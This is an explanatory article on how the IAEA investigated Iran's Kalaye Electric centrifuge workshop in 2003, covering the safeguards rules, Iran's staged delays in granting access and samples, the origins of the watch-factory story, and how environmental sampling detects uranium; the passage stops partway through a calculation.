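# Iran's Kalaye Electric Company and the problem of false commercial explanations at inspected sites

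## How nuclear inspectors come to ask about an undeclared site

In 2003, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear activities, had a dispute over the Tehran workshop of Kalaye Electric, an Iranian company. Iran told the inspectors that the workshop had made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but had never handled uranium. It let them in by stages over about five and a half months. In November 2003, the IAEA reported that dust the inspectors had collected there in August contained particles of enriched uranium. Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop.

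The workshop was an undeclared site, meaning a place that the inspected party has not reported to inspectors and that may hold activity it had to report. Whether Iran had to report the workshop depended on one technical fact that needs some background.

### Enrichment and the duty to declare

Natural uranium is almost entirely U-238, with about 0.7% of the lighter U-235, which most reactors and uranium bombs rely on. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a gaseous uranium compound, at high speed. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in U-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link many of them in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas to the next.

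Low enriched uranium (LEU), which has more U-235 than natural uranium but less than 20%, fuels power reactors. High enriched uranium (HEU), which has 20% or more, fuels some reactors and is one of the two materials from which states make nuclear weapons. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both LEU and HEU. The IAEA treats HEU containing 25 kilograms of U-235 as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, gives that figure in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

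Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks on their nuclear material. Iran's safeguards agreement sets the terms of those checks. It has been in force since May 1974, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/214, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). The duties it imposes apply to nuclear material. Under Article 34(c), uranium pure enough for enrichment or for fuel becomes subject to full accounting when it leaves the plant that made it or enters the country. Articles 8 and 42 oblige Iran to hand over design information on every "facility". Article 98 defines a facility as either one of a list of plants, including an "isotope separation plant" (an enrichment plant), or any other place that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material.

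The effective kilogram is an accounting unit. For natural uranium, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by 0.0001, so ten tonnes make one effective kilogram. Iran cited the threshold of one effective kilogram to explain why it had not reported a 1991 import of 1,800 kilograms of uranium compounds. Those compounds contained about 1.3 tonnes of uranium, or about 0.13 effective kilograms, and Iran said it had understood that so small an amount did not need to be reported. The IAEA rejected that reading in its first written report on the case, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), dated 6 June. The threshold determines only whether a state must announce an import in advance, and the material itself must be accounted for whatever its weight. The "isotope separation plant" half of the definition also has no minimum quantity, so a small enrichment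 test was not exempt because of its size.

The rules differ for machinery without uranium. The IAEA stated explicitly in its June report that Iran had no duty to declare a workshop producing centrifuge components. Even a full enrichment plant could go undeclared for years, because under the rules in force until 26 February 2003, Iran had to provide design information on a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material went in. This is presumably why the IAEA did not include the large plant Iran had been secretly building at Natanz in the failures it listed that June. On 26 February Iran accepted a stricter rule requiring it to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

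So Iran could make rotors and casings at Kalaye without telling anyone. But to feed UF6 into a finished centrifuge there, it had to account for the uranium, list the workshop as a facility, and give the IAEA the workshop's design information beforehand. The IAEA later counted among Iran's breaches both its unreported use of UF6 to test centrifuges and its failure to provide design information for a centrifuge testing facility.

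In February 2003 Iranian officials acknowledged the work on centrifuge components at Kalaye, but said that no nuclear material had been used there or anywhere else in the centrifuge programme because all testing had relied on simulation. If that was true, Iran had broken no rule at Kalaye and the inspectors had no ordinary right to be there. If it was false, Iran had hidden both uranium and a nuclear facility.

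There was some reason to doubt Iran's account. At Natanz, Iran had already installed more than 100 of about 1,000 centrifuges planned for a pilot plant, and it intended the main plant to hold over 50,000. The IAEA wanted to know how the programme could have got that far without ever running a centrifuge on UF6. If Iran had run such tests, a workshop that made centrifuge parts was an obvious place to look. A visit alone would not settle the question, because an owner can take test machines away, but uranium dust is much harder to remove. The IAEA therefore also asked for environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth and laboratories search the dust for microscopic particles of nuclear material.

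### How Kalaye came to notice

Detecting secret nuclear facilities usually takes intelligence capabilities that the IAEA does not have, Heinonen writes in the UNIDIR study. The agency relies on information from governments, satellite images, scientific papers and public information. Its staff compare this material with the state's declarations and their own inspection results. If they find inconsistencies, the state gets the first chance to explain them.

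In Iran's case, the public information came from the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile opposition group, which announced on 14 August 2002 that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group's speaker, Alireza Jafarzadeh, also named "Kala-Electric", which he said was a front company that Iran's atomic energy organisation had set up to run the Natanz project (Jafarzadeh 2002, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*). He gave the company's office address in Tehran and named its director, who he said also headed Natanz. The company was therefore publicly known six months before the workshop was, though only as a name and an office.

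IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei raised Natanz and Arak with Iran's vice president in September 2002. They agreed that ElBaradei would visit in October, but the visit was postponed to 21 and 22 February 2003. On 20 February, the NCRI held another news conference, in Washington. In its statement, *Iran's Clandestine Nuclear Projects* (2003), the NCRI placed centrifuge testing at a site on the Ab-Ali highway, "next to Kemi Daroo Company", under the cover of Kala Electric. It said the site "has been registered as a watch making factory." Baragona's Voice of America report, *Iran / Nuclear (L-O)* (2003), repeated the watch-factory claim the same day.

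There were reasons to doubt the tip. The NCRI wanted the Iranian government gone, and the same statement asserts that Iran had bought four nuclear warheads from Kazakhstan in the early 1990s. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of the information in the August 2002 disclosures later proved accurate. On the workshop, the group had given details that others could check. *Kalaye Electric* (2005), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, credits the NCRI with being the first to name the site publicly. The institute later found the neighbouring building in a satellite photograph, with "Chemi Daroo" written on the roof in Farsi. This confirms the address, but not what went on inside or the watch-factory registration, for which the NCRI offered no document. The institute also notes that "Kalaye Electric" means "electric goods",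 an unremarkable name for a company. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, lists the company as state-owned and subordinate to the atomic energy organisation, so any commercial identity it had was only formal.

During the February talks in Iran, the IAEA's head of safeguards brought up "information in open sources" about possible enrichment at the workshop and asked to see the site.

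### Three possible grounds for entry

Inspectors could not use routine inspections to examine Kalaye. Under Article 72 of the safeguards agreement, they may check a state's reports against its records and verify the material it has declared. Article 76(c) limits their access on these visits to the records and to "strategic points", which the two sides agree on using the design information for declared facilities. Iran had not declared Kalaye as a facility, so it had no strategic points.

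Under Article 73, the IAEA may seek access to places outside the routine list through a special inspection. It may call for one if it considers that the information Iran has provided, including explanations, "is not adequate" for the IAEA to fulfil its responsibilities. But Article 77 requires the two sides to consult at once, and the IAEA gets access to the additional place "in agreement with the Government of Iran". If Iran objects, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, or to a tribunal of three arbitrators, for which each side has thirty days to name its own. The Board can act faster under Article 18 by deciding that access is "essential and urgent" and calling on Iran to grant it without delay, whatever the state of the dispute. If Iran still refused, the Board could report it to the UN Security Council under Article 19.

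The IAEA had hardly ever used this power, and Heinonen counts only two attempts. Romania itself requested the first, in 1992, to clear up plutonium work that its former communist government had concealed. The second was in North Korea, which refused access after the Board declared it essential and urgent in February 1993, and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. Governments had also disagreed over how far such powers should go. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1997), some held that the IAEA should verify what states declared and not go on "fishing expeditions" for undeclared material. The Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections only after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991.

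The third ground was the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, including to places where a state has declared no nuclear material. It also requires the state to report nuclear research that involves no such material, so it is well suited to a place like Kalaye. Iran had not accepted it. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it until 2006, then applied it again from 2016 to 2021 under a later nuclear deal.

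Iranian officials used this gap, telling the IAEA that visits and sampling of the kind it wanted were obligatory only with an Additional Protocol in force. This overstated the law because it left out Article 73. But it was close to right about Iran's position that week, because until the Board ruled or an arbitration ended, no one could point to a duty to open that particular site.

The IAEA did not invoke Article 73. It conceded in its June report that a component workshop need not be declared, and asked Iran to allow the visit and the samples "in light of its stated policy of transparency". Its reasons can only be inferred, but its legal position was difficult. Member states disagree about the IAEA's right to enter places where there may be no nuclear material, and the Congressional Research Service judges that the Board is more likely to back a special inspection the closer the link between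 the place and such material. At Kalaye, the IAEA needed the samples to show that link. Without them, it would have had to argue for compulsory access based on an exile group's press statement, despite Iran's flat denial. A demand under Article 73 might also have put Iran's cooperation at risk. North Korea had just left the NPT, while Iran was showing ElBaradei round Natanz and agreeing to stricter reporting.

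The inspectors were asking for voluntary cooperation, so Iran could refuse without breaking any rule, and at first it did. But a government that has advertised its transparency loses some credibility with each refusal. In June the Board publicly welcomed Iran's "reaffirmed commitment to full transparency" and said it expected Iran to grant all necessary access. According to the IAEA's August report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the inspectors repeated the sampling request in July on the same voluntary basis. Iran gave way in August, before negotiations on the Additional Protocol had begun.

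### Cover claims and confidentiality claims

A cover claim is a false account of what a site is or does. The watch-factory registration was one, if the NCRI had its facts right. Iran's statement that no nuclear material had ever been in the workshop was another. This was the better cover because much of Iran's account was true. Iran admitted to the centrifuge parts, which it did not have to disclose, but denied that uranium, which it was required to declare, had been there.

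A confidentiality claim is a request to limit what inspectors see on the grounds that full access would reveal secrets. It may be honest or a pretext. Article 5 of the safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and under Article 8(c) Iran can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design information on Iranian premises instead of sending it to Vienna. Neither provision allows Iran to withhold what a facility is, and Article 43(a) requires Iran to declare the facility's "general character, purpose, nominal capacity and geographic location."

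Inspectors check cover claims and confidentiality claims differently. A cover claim concerns a fact about the site, so they test it against evidence the owner does not control, such as purchases, satellite images or dust. Offering to protect the owner's secrets does not help them test it. With a confidentiality claim, they have to work out whether they can answer their question without seeing the secret. The usual solution is managed access, meaning entry under agreed limits such as covered equipment or fixed routes. The IAEA tried something similar in 2008, when Iran objected that questions about suspected weapons work would expose its conventional military and missile programmes. The IAEA proposed several ways for Iran to show that the work was not nuclear without revealing the military details. Iran did not provide the information, so the IAEA could not tell whether Iran's concern about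 secrets was sincere.

Both claims can arise at one site. A real watchmaker may have designs to protect, and a hidden centrifuge workshop has industrial secrets too. Inspectors who mistake a cover story for a request for confidentiality may agree to put sheets over the machines they came to find. If they treat every such request as a cover story, they will accuse honest firms. Iran's recorded objection at Kalaye in February 2003 was that it had no duty to let inspectors check its officials' description of the workshop, and did not concern secrets.

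## What Iran said about the Kalaye workshop and how access was delayed

Iran refused the IAEA's first request to see the Kalaye workshop, in February 2003, then allowed access in stages until inspectors took samples there in August. The best record of what Iranian officials said in those months is ElBaradei's reports to the Board in June, August and November 2003. Later accounts add that Iran passed the workshop off as a watch factory. ElBaradei recorded the officials' statements about Kalaye in some detail but did not mention watches, so the source of that story needs to be traced separately.

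### From the first request to the first sample

The IAEA asked to visit the workshop and take environmental samples there. The day counts in the table start from 22 February, the last day of ElBaradei's trip to Iran, because the IAEA did not record the exact day of the request. It also did not give exact dates for the March and May visits, so the table gives a range or a latest date for them.

| Date in 2003 | Day | What the IAEA asked for | What Iran did |
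|---|---|---|---|
| 21–22 February | 0 | A visit and samples | Refused both |
| March | 7–37 | A visit | Let inspectors into part of the site and kept one building shut |
| 5 May | 72 | A visit and samples | Opened the whole workshop in May (by day 98 at the latest), but allowed no samples |
| 7–11 June | 105–109 | Samples, during a visit by centrifuge experts | Had said it would consider this, but allowed none |
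| 10–13 July | 138–141 | Samples | Refused "at this stage" |
| 23–25 July | 151–153 | Samples, as part of the next mission | Proposed a timetable ending on 15 August |
| 9–12 August | 168–171 | Samples | Allowed them |

The starting date of ElBaradei's trip is slightly uncertain. The IAEA dated the trip to 21–22 February in its June report and to 20–21 February in its November report. The June dates fit the press coverage better. In *USA* (2003), a dispatch of 20 February, Reuters expected him in Iran on the 21st and 22nd. UN News's *In Iran, IAEA chief sees uranium enrichment facility under construction* (2003) described a three-day programme ending on a Sunday, so it would have begun on Friday the 21st.

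By this count, the IAEA waited 168 days for its first sample from the workshop. Inspectors had seen the whole workshop within 98 days, but they waited at least 70 more before they could wipe a surface there.

During the March visit, Iranian officials kept one of the workshop buildings closed. They told the inspectors that it was used for storage and that no keys were available. In June the IAEA told the Board only that inspectors had seen "limited parts of the location". It described the locked building in November, after Iran had admitted the uranium tests. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that named the workshop, had said on 20 February that Iran planned to lock a test building at Natanz during the inspection and call it a warehouse.

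By then, Iranian officials almost certainly knew what the samples were for. In March an unnamed source at the IAEA told Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, that the agency had concluded that Iran had already fed UF6 into centrifuges at an undisclosed location. Iran continued to stress its openness in public, although the inspectors had still not seen the whole workshop. On 29 April its deputy foreign minister, G. Ali Khoshroo, said that Iran was giving the IAEA information "in great detail and with complete transparency", the magazine Arms Control Today reported.

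On 5 May ElBaradei repeated both requests in person to Gholamreza Aghazadeh, a vice president of Iran and the head of its atomic energy organisation. The full visit probably took place after that meeting, since ElBaradei was still asking for permission to send inspectors. Iran was also slow to answer written questions about its centrifuge, laser and heavy water programmes. The IAEA had sent them on 26 February, and the answers arrived 98 days later, on 4 June. That was two days before ElBaradei's first written report, too late for the IAEA to follow up on the answers in the report.

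When that report went to the Board, Iranian officials had just indicated they would consider allowing samples during the centrifuge experts' visit of 7 to 11 June. The experts left without taking any. The Board met a week later and took note of ElBaradei's call for Iran to permit the sampling.

ElBaradei returned to Tehran on 9 July, and President Mohammad Khatami said Iran was ready to cooperate fully. Over the next four days, Khatami's officials again refused the sampling request. They also refused visits to two other suspected sites, near the town of Hashtgerd, and said they were not yet ready to discuss the centrifuge experts' conclusions. They told the IAEA they wanted to propose a "comprehensive solution" to all the enrichment questions, but that this would take some time.

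Ten days after those talks ended, Iran's atomic energy organisation sent a letter proposing a timetable for urgent issues. The IAEA replied on 25 July that it would send a team, on the understanding that the team would take samples at the workshop, visit the sites near Hashtgerd and discuss the experts' findings and the samples from Natanz. This left Iran 15 days to prepare. MideastWeb's web log post *Did Iran launch a crash nuclear weapon program?* (spring 2004) suggested two explanations for the delays: officials were arguing among themselves about how much to admit, or they were stalling while others cleaned the site. The IAEA's chronology is not enough to show which explanation is right, and both may be.

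### The rebuilt workshop and the missing centrifuges

The inspectors who arrived on 9 August found that the premises had changed considerably. Melissa Fleming, an IAEA spokesperson, told RFE/RL (2003), a broadcaster funded by the US government, that the site "had been rebuilt in a way that could have consequences" for accurate sampling. The Institute for Science and International Security later wrote that Iran had removed equipment and moved internal walls.

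Iranian officials said they were turning the workshop from a storage facility into a laboratory for non-destructive analysis, which measures a material without using it up or taking it apart. This agreed with what they had told inspectors in March about the locked building. It could also fit their February statement that the workshop had made centrifuge parts. In August they said that the research and assembly work had moved to Natanz in 2002, which would have left space for storage. The Institute for Science and International Security, however, describes Kalaye as a main manufacturing site for components even after that move. The IAEA warned that the changes might affect both the samples and its ability to check what Iran said about past work there, but it did not call the explanation false.

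The timing of the building work is harder to explain than its purpose. In August the IAEA compared the premises with what inspectors had seen in March. In November it wrote that the changes had been made since the visits "in March and May". If the later wording is exact, Iran did at least some of the work after inspectors had seen the whole workshop, while their request for samples was still open. A government that wanted the samples to clear it had good reason to let inspectors take them before the work began.

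Iran changed its account of the workshop's purpose during the same August visit. In February its officials had said that Kalaye made components, and that tests of centrifuge rotors (the spinning tubes inside the machines) took place at a Tehran university and at the atomic energy organisation. In August they said that the centrifuge programme had been concentrated at Kalaye from 1997 to 2002, and that staff there had assembled and tested whole machines. They still denied using uranium, and said the tests had not used an inert gas (a harmless substitute for UF6) either, although they had earlier described rotor tests both with and without it. In October they changed their account again and reported a 1998 test with xenon, an inert gas.

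It is also unclear when Iran removed the test equipment. Iran told the IAEA that it dismantled the test facility at the end of 2002, before anyone had asked to visit. Iran Watch dates the dismantling to the spring of 2003, which would mean workers were removing the equipment while the IAEA was asking for access. The Institute for Science and International Security cites a media report that American satellite images showed equipment leaving the site after the exile group had named it. This supports the later date, but the evidence is third-hand. Iran could also have removed the equipment in more than one load.

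The Board increased the pressure on Iran on 12 September with a resolution that gave it until the end of October to remedy its failures and cooperate fully. The resolution called this "essential and urgent", the phrase that Article 18 of the safeguards agreement uses for binding demands. Iran then gave inspectors quick access to some places. On 5 October it let them into three locations at Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in western Tehran that had recently appeared in press reports, and they took samples on the same visit. They saw no work they could link to enrichment.

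In early October, Iranian officials were still giving false answers about the centrifuges from Kalaye. They told inspectors that all of the machines had been scrapped and that there was nothing to examine. Iran had in fact stored them elsewhere in Tehran, at a site that Iran Watch identifies as Pars Trash, a subsidiary of Kalaye Electric. Iran showed the machines to inspectors at Natanz on 30 and 31 October, 250 days after the first request to see the workshop and about a week after the letter in which it admitted testing centrifuges with uranium. The IAEA's experts immediately examined them and took samples.

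The false statement about scrap differs in legal weight from the earlier refusals. In June the IAEA did not list the refusal of access to Kalaye among Iran's breaches, but in November it listed a failure "on many occasions", "through concealment", to help the agency apply safeguards.

### Where the watch-factory story comes from

The watch-factory story began with the exile group's news conference of 20 February 2003, and its first versions differ. In the written statement, the sentence about a watch-factory registration follows one about the site and its cover company, and could refer to either. Reuters reported the claim as being about a facility "under the cover of a watch-making factory by the name of Kala Electric". Both versions come from Soona Samsami's exile group, and neither includes a claim that Iran had told the IAEA anything about watches.

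Within a month, Bellona was presenting an exile group's claim about a registration as an Iranian statement. It wrote in March that, according to the group, secret testing could be going on at a site "claimed by Teheran to be a watch factory". On 19 March Digges (2003), also writing for Bellona, attributed the suspicion to American intelligence as well as the exile group, and described a facility "that Teheran has reported is a watch factory". The IAEA's spokespeople declined to discuss the matter with Digges.

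The clearest version came in March 2005, when the Institute for Science and International Security wrote that Iran had answered the February 2003 request by saying the facility was a watch factory that also made a few centrifuge components. The institute cited no source, but it follows the IAEA's work closely and may have heard this from someone who was present. Its version is also compatible with the IAEA's reports, since ElBaradei could have left out the watches as irrelevant once Iranian officials had admitted to the centrifuge parts. But the institute could equally have combined the press version of March 2003 with the admission that the IAEA published that June.

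Iran Watch is more cautious and writes that the company "was reportedly registered" as a watch-making factory. Its profile places the factory in Ab-Ali, 18 miles east of Tehran. The exile group had given an address in Tehran, two and a half kilometres along the highway that leads to Ab-Ali, and the satellite photograph of the neighbouring building confirmed it. Reuters, reporting the news conference, put the site in the town of Ab-Ali, "about 18 miles" out. Iran Watch gives the same wrong town and the same distance, so its "reportedly" most likely goes back to the same news conference and is not independent evidence.

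In another version, Kalaye really had been a clock factory. Moon of Alabama's *A “False Wall In A Tehran Clock Factory”* (2012), a post on a partisan blog, disputes a line in the *New York Times* that inspectors had found centrifuges behind a false wall in a Tehran clock factory. One reader looking for the origin of the phrase found a 2011 article on arms control verification that called Kalaye "originally a clock factory", which Iran's atomic energy organisation had acquired in the 1990s. Another found a 2009 *New York Times* article that also mentioned a former clock factory. If so, the registration may have been left over from an earlier business. That would make it a stronger cover than an invented one, because old records and neighbours' memories would support it. The IAEA's reports contain no evidence on this point.

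There is even less evidence for the false wall. The idea may have come from news accounts before March 2004, mentioned by MideastWeb, of a secret space behind a wall of boxes. But the newspaper's version conflicts with the IAEA's record, in which Iranian officials themselves presented the Kalaye centrifuges at Natanz after first saying they were scrap.

An exile group certainly said the site was registered as a watch factory, but nobody has published the registration. The claim that Iran told inspectors the same thing rests on one unsourced sentence from 2005 and on later writers who repeat it. None of these accounts comes from a named inspector or an Iranian document. According to the IAEA's record, Iranian officials acknowledged the centrifuge parts in the first conversation about the workshop. This conflicts with the popular version, in which Iran said the site made watches and inspectors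 then discovered centrifuge work.

### Who owned the company

Iran Watch lists Kalaye Electric as state-owned, but Iran may at first have said otherwise. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, writes in *Iran's Dubious Track Record* that Iranian authorities initially called the company private and unconnected with the atomic industry, although its chairman was the head of the atomic energy organisation. If Ben Taleblu means the head in 2003, the chairman was Aghazadeh, whom ElBaradei asked on 5 May for access to the workshop.

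The IAEA did not record a claim of private ownership in its 2003 accounts of the workshop, so Ben Taleblu is the only source for that claim. Ben Taleblu also repeats the watch-factory story as a statement to the IAEA, which is a reason to treat the rest of the account with some care. Kalaye's link to the state is much better supported. Iran said in August 2003 that its centrifuge programme had been based mainly at the atomic energy organisation's premises in Tehran until 1997, then at Kalaye until 2002, and then at Natanz. Kalaye housed a state programme between its periods at two state sites, so it was not meaningfully an independent business. The letter that made sampling possible also came from the atomic energy organisation's vice president for nuclear safety and safeguards.

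Private ownership would not have changed Iran's duties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, whoever carries them out, so UF6 in a private workshop had to be declared just as it would in a government laboratory. But a private label could make the place less likely to attract attention and let officials say they did not know what went on there.

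After its exposure, the company worked on four centrifuge models, according to Iran Watch, and the European Union holds it responsible for building the enrichment plant at Fordow. The UN Security Council put the company on its sanctions list in December 2006, which obliged states to freeze its assets. It came off the list on 18 October 2023, when those sanctions expired, and was relisted on 28 September 2025, when UN sanctions on Iran returned.

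### The reasons Iran gave for refusing

In February, Iran mainly argued that it had no legal obligation to grant such access without an Additional Protocol. The argument was respectable, since the IAEA itself relied on Iran's promise of transparency. Even in its stern September resolution, the Board asked Iran to act in accordance with the Additional Protocol "as a confidence building measure", which is not how it would describe an existing obligation.

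Iran's position was valid only if no uranium had entered the workshop, and Iran knew that uranium had. The Carnegie Endowment (2007), an American think tank, made this point when Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, used a similar argument about Natanz. Soltanieh had written that Iran had no legal obligation to notify the IAEA of that plant before ElBaradei's visit in February 2003. Carnegie called this incorrect because Iran fed UF6 into a centrifuge there on 25 June 2003 and so had to give notice 180 days earlier, in December 2002. Carnegie also called it misleading because Soltanieh had left out the undeclared tests at Kalaye.

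The legal argument also doesn't explain the order of events. No Additional Protocol was in force when Iran opened part of the workshop in March, opened all of it in May, or allowed samples in August, so Iran's answer changed without a change in the law. By July, at least in the IAEA's account, officials had stopped saying that they had no duty to allow samples and were saying instead that they needed time.

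Iran cited several practical obstacles to access. It said in March that there were no keys, in July that officials were not ready, and in October that the centrifuges had been scrapped. Each obstacle, if real, would have prevented inspectors from seeing something that day, and none implied that Iran objected in principle. The October claim was false. The IAEA never reported whether anyone had really lost the keys.

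Iranian officials also raised secrecy later, when discussing the terms of the Additional Protocol. On 26 August, two weeks after the sampling, an Iranian government spokesman said that Iran was open to unannounced inspections of its nuclear installations but wanted guarantees that inspectors would respect military or strategic secrets (RFE/RL, 2003). The next day the Iranian news agency quoted Ali-Akbar Salehi, Iran's representative to the IAEA, as saying that Iran wanted to clear up questions about such inspections in order to protect its sovereignty. Neither man is on record as saying that the Kalaye workshop held a military secret.

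Iran also had sanctions in mind. In the letter of 21 October that admitted the tests, Aghazadeh asked the IAEA to take account of Iran's "concerns and constraints" over disclosing past activities, above all the fear that "illegal sanctions" would expand. This explanation came after the event and was partly an excuse, but the motive is believable. Iran had bought centrifuge parts abroad through intermediaries, and a full account of the programme would have helped other governments find the sellers and cut them off. Sanctions also gave Iran a reason to withhold access as leverage. In mid-March, according to Digges, the government-controlled *Tehran Times* urged Iran to stop further IAEA visits until the United States lifted recently renewed sanctions. Hamid-Reza Assefi of the foreign ministry said Iran was ready to negotiate over tighter safeguards but needed "to know what benefit" it would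 get.

In 2003, Iran limited which buildings at Kalaye inspectors could enter, when they could enter, and whether they could take wipe samples from the walls. Iranian officials are not on record as telling the IAEA that a visit would expose trade secrets, such as a product design, a manufacturing method or a customer's business. They never asked to cover machines or to keep inspectors to a fixed route.

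## The evidence that overturned Iran's account

Until October 2003, Iran maintained that it had developed the centrifuges for Natanz without first testing them on uranium. By then, centrifuge experts had judged this impossible, the IAEA had found that 1.9 kilograms of UF6 were missing from Iran's stock, and wipe samples taken at Kalaye in August had shown HEU. None of these findings proved on its own that Iran had run tests at the workshop. Most of the HEU later turned out to have come from abroad, as Iran had said.

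### The centrifuge experts' judgement

During their June 2003 visit, the IAEA's centrifuge experts asked Iranian officials how Iran had developed the machines at Natanz. The officials repeated that they had run simulations instead of testing with uranium, and said they had started in 1997 from published information. According to the IAEA's August report, the experts recognised the machines as an early European design. They also judged that nobody could have developed enrichment technology to the level seen at Natanz from open sources and simulations without testing it with UF6. The IAEA sent these findings to Iran on 24 June.

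Spinning an empty rotor in a vacuum shows an engineer whether it is balanced and whether the bearings last. The test doesn't show how well the machine separates isotopes, because that depends on how the UF6 gas circulates inside it. UF6 also corrodes many materials and turns solid if the pressure or temperature is wrong, so it can cause failures that never occur in an empty machine.

The experts asked in particular about two numbers in Iran's calculations, the enrichment factor and the separative output. The enrichment factor is the ratio of U-235 in a centrifuge's product to U-235 in its feed, and the separative output measures how much enrichment one machine achieves. Multiplying the separative output by the number of machines gives the output of the whole plant, so if each machine did 20% less than its designers assumed, a plant planned for 50,000 centrifuges would need 62,500. Iranian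 officials said they had taken the numbers from an original centrifuge drawing and from theoretical calculations, and had done no experiments. The experts asked to see the drawing. Iran showed them redrawn copies in August, including a design for a cascade of 164 machines, but did not produce the drawings they had asked for until early October.

In August, Iran also withdrew its claim that the programme was home-grown. It now said it had decided to start the programme in 1985, had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987, and had bought about 2,000 components and some subassemblies abroad. This agreed with the experts' finding about a European design but weakened their argument about testing. They had ruled out development from open sources alone, whereas Iran now said it had started with drawings and parts of an existing machine, and copying a proven design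 requires less testing.

According to the IAEA's report of 10 November 2003, reprinted in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2005), the experts still thought that Iran's claim never to have put UF6 or a substitute gas into a centrifuge was inconsistent with other countries' experience. Few countries have developed centrifuges, so this was an informed generalisation from a small number of cases. It also did not indicate where in Iran any tests had taken place.

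A similar dispute gives some idea of how reliable such reasoning is. Iran was building a plant at Esfahan to turn uranium ore concentrate into UF6, and said it had designed the most difficult steps from a foreign supplier's drawings without testing them. The IAEA's experts thought this was also contrary to normal practice, and they were right to suspect hidden tests. On 9 October Iran admitted that it had made practically all the important compounds in experiments between 1981 and 1993. But when the experts compared the supplier's documents with the plant in 2004, the IAEA concluded that Iran had based the design on them, as it had said, except for two processes.

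### The missing UF6

Testing a centrifuge properly requires UF6, and Iran's 1991 import included about 1,005 kilograms of it, in one large cylinder and two small ones. In March 2003, inspectors found that 1.9 kilograms were missing from the small cylinders. Iranian officials said they had not processed any of the UF6 or used it in centrifuge tests. They suggested that the valves had failed and the material had evaporated in storage, where summer temperatures reached 55°C.

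Iran's explanation was chemically possible. UF6 is solid at room temperature and, at normal pressure, turns directly into gas at about 56°C, so a hot cylinder with a bad valve would lose material. The escaping gas would react with moisture in the air and leave solid uranium compounds on nearby surfaces. The cylinders had been in a building at the Tehran research reactor. Iran's atomic energy organisation asked the IAEA to take samples there, and the samples contained traces of UF6.

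The IAEA judged Iran's explanation of a leak "not technically credible", though it did not give its reasons in the report. In October 2003 Iran withdrew the explanation and said it had used the 1.9 kilograms to test centrifuges at Kalaye.

Iran then had to find another explanation for the traces in the storage building. In February 2004 it attributed them to other bottles, containing UF6 from its own conversion experiments, which it said it had stored there in 1997 and 1998. In September 2004 the IAEA still considered a leaking bottle technically implausible and said it could take the question further only if new information appeared. The samples had correctly shown uranium in the building, but this had seemed to support a story that Iran later abandoned.

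The missing UF6 was about 0.2% of the import and contained about 1.3 kilograms of uranium. That was enough for small experiments, since tests on single machines need little gas and the operator can collect and reuse it. The experts believed that Iran must have tested its machines with UF6, and Iran could not convincingly account for the missing material, though the shortfall did not show what had happened to it.

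After the admission, Iran said the uranium was still inside the dismantled test equipment. In July 2004 inspectors recovered about 650 grams of uranium from that equipment, roughly half the amount in the missing UF6. Uranium clings to the insides of pipes and pumps, so incomplete recovery is not surprising. The result supports Iran's revised explanation but does not account for all of the material.

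### How environmental sampling works

Environmental sampling starts with squares of cotton cloth, about ten centimetres across, which technicians pack in a clean room. An inspector wearing fresh gloves wipes places where dust collects and cleaners rarely reach, such as ventilation grilles, the tops of door frames and the undersides of machines. Each cloth goes into its own sealed bag, which goes inside a second bag marked with a code.

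The inspectors also need control samples. An unused cloth from the same kit shows whether the cloths had uranium on them before they were used. A wipe of the inspectors' clothing shows whether they could have carried in dust from the last nuclear plant they visited. At a new plant, the IAEA takes baseline samples before any nuclear material arrives, for comparison with later results.

The samples go first to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, for screening. Gamma-ray detectors pick up radioactive material, and X-ray fluorescence shows roughly how much uranium is on a cloth. The results help analysts choose which cloths to examine closely and keep heavily contaminated ones away from instruments meant for tiny traces.

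Analysts can dissolve a whole cloth and measure all its uranium together, but this gives only an average. Suppose a cloth holds 999 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size containing 36% U-235. The average would be about 0.75% U-235, barely above the natural 0.71%. Measuring the particles one at a time would reveal the enriched one.

Technicians first have to find the uranium particles in the dust on the cloth. They can use suction to move the dust onto a small disc. In one method, an instrument scans the disc with a beam of ions that knocks atoms out of the surface, and records where uranium comes off. In another, technicians cover the particles with a plastic film and place them in a research reactor. Neutrons split some of the U-235 atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the plastic that show where the particle is.

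Mass spectrometry then shows which isotopes the particle contains. The instrument gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply. Detectors count the atoms at each mass, so analysts learn how much U-235, U-238 and the rarer U-234 and U-236 the particle has.

A speck of dust contains enough atoms for a precise measurement. Take a sphere of uranium dioxide one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across:

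- Its volume is π/6 cubic micrometres, or about 0.52 × 10⁻¹² cubic centimetres.
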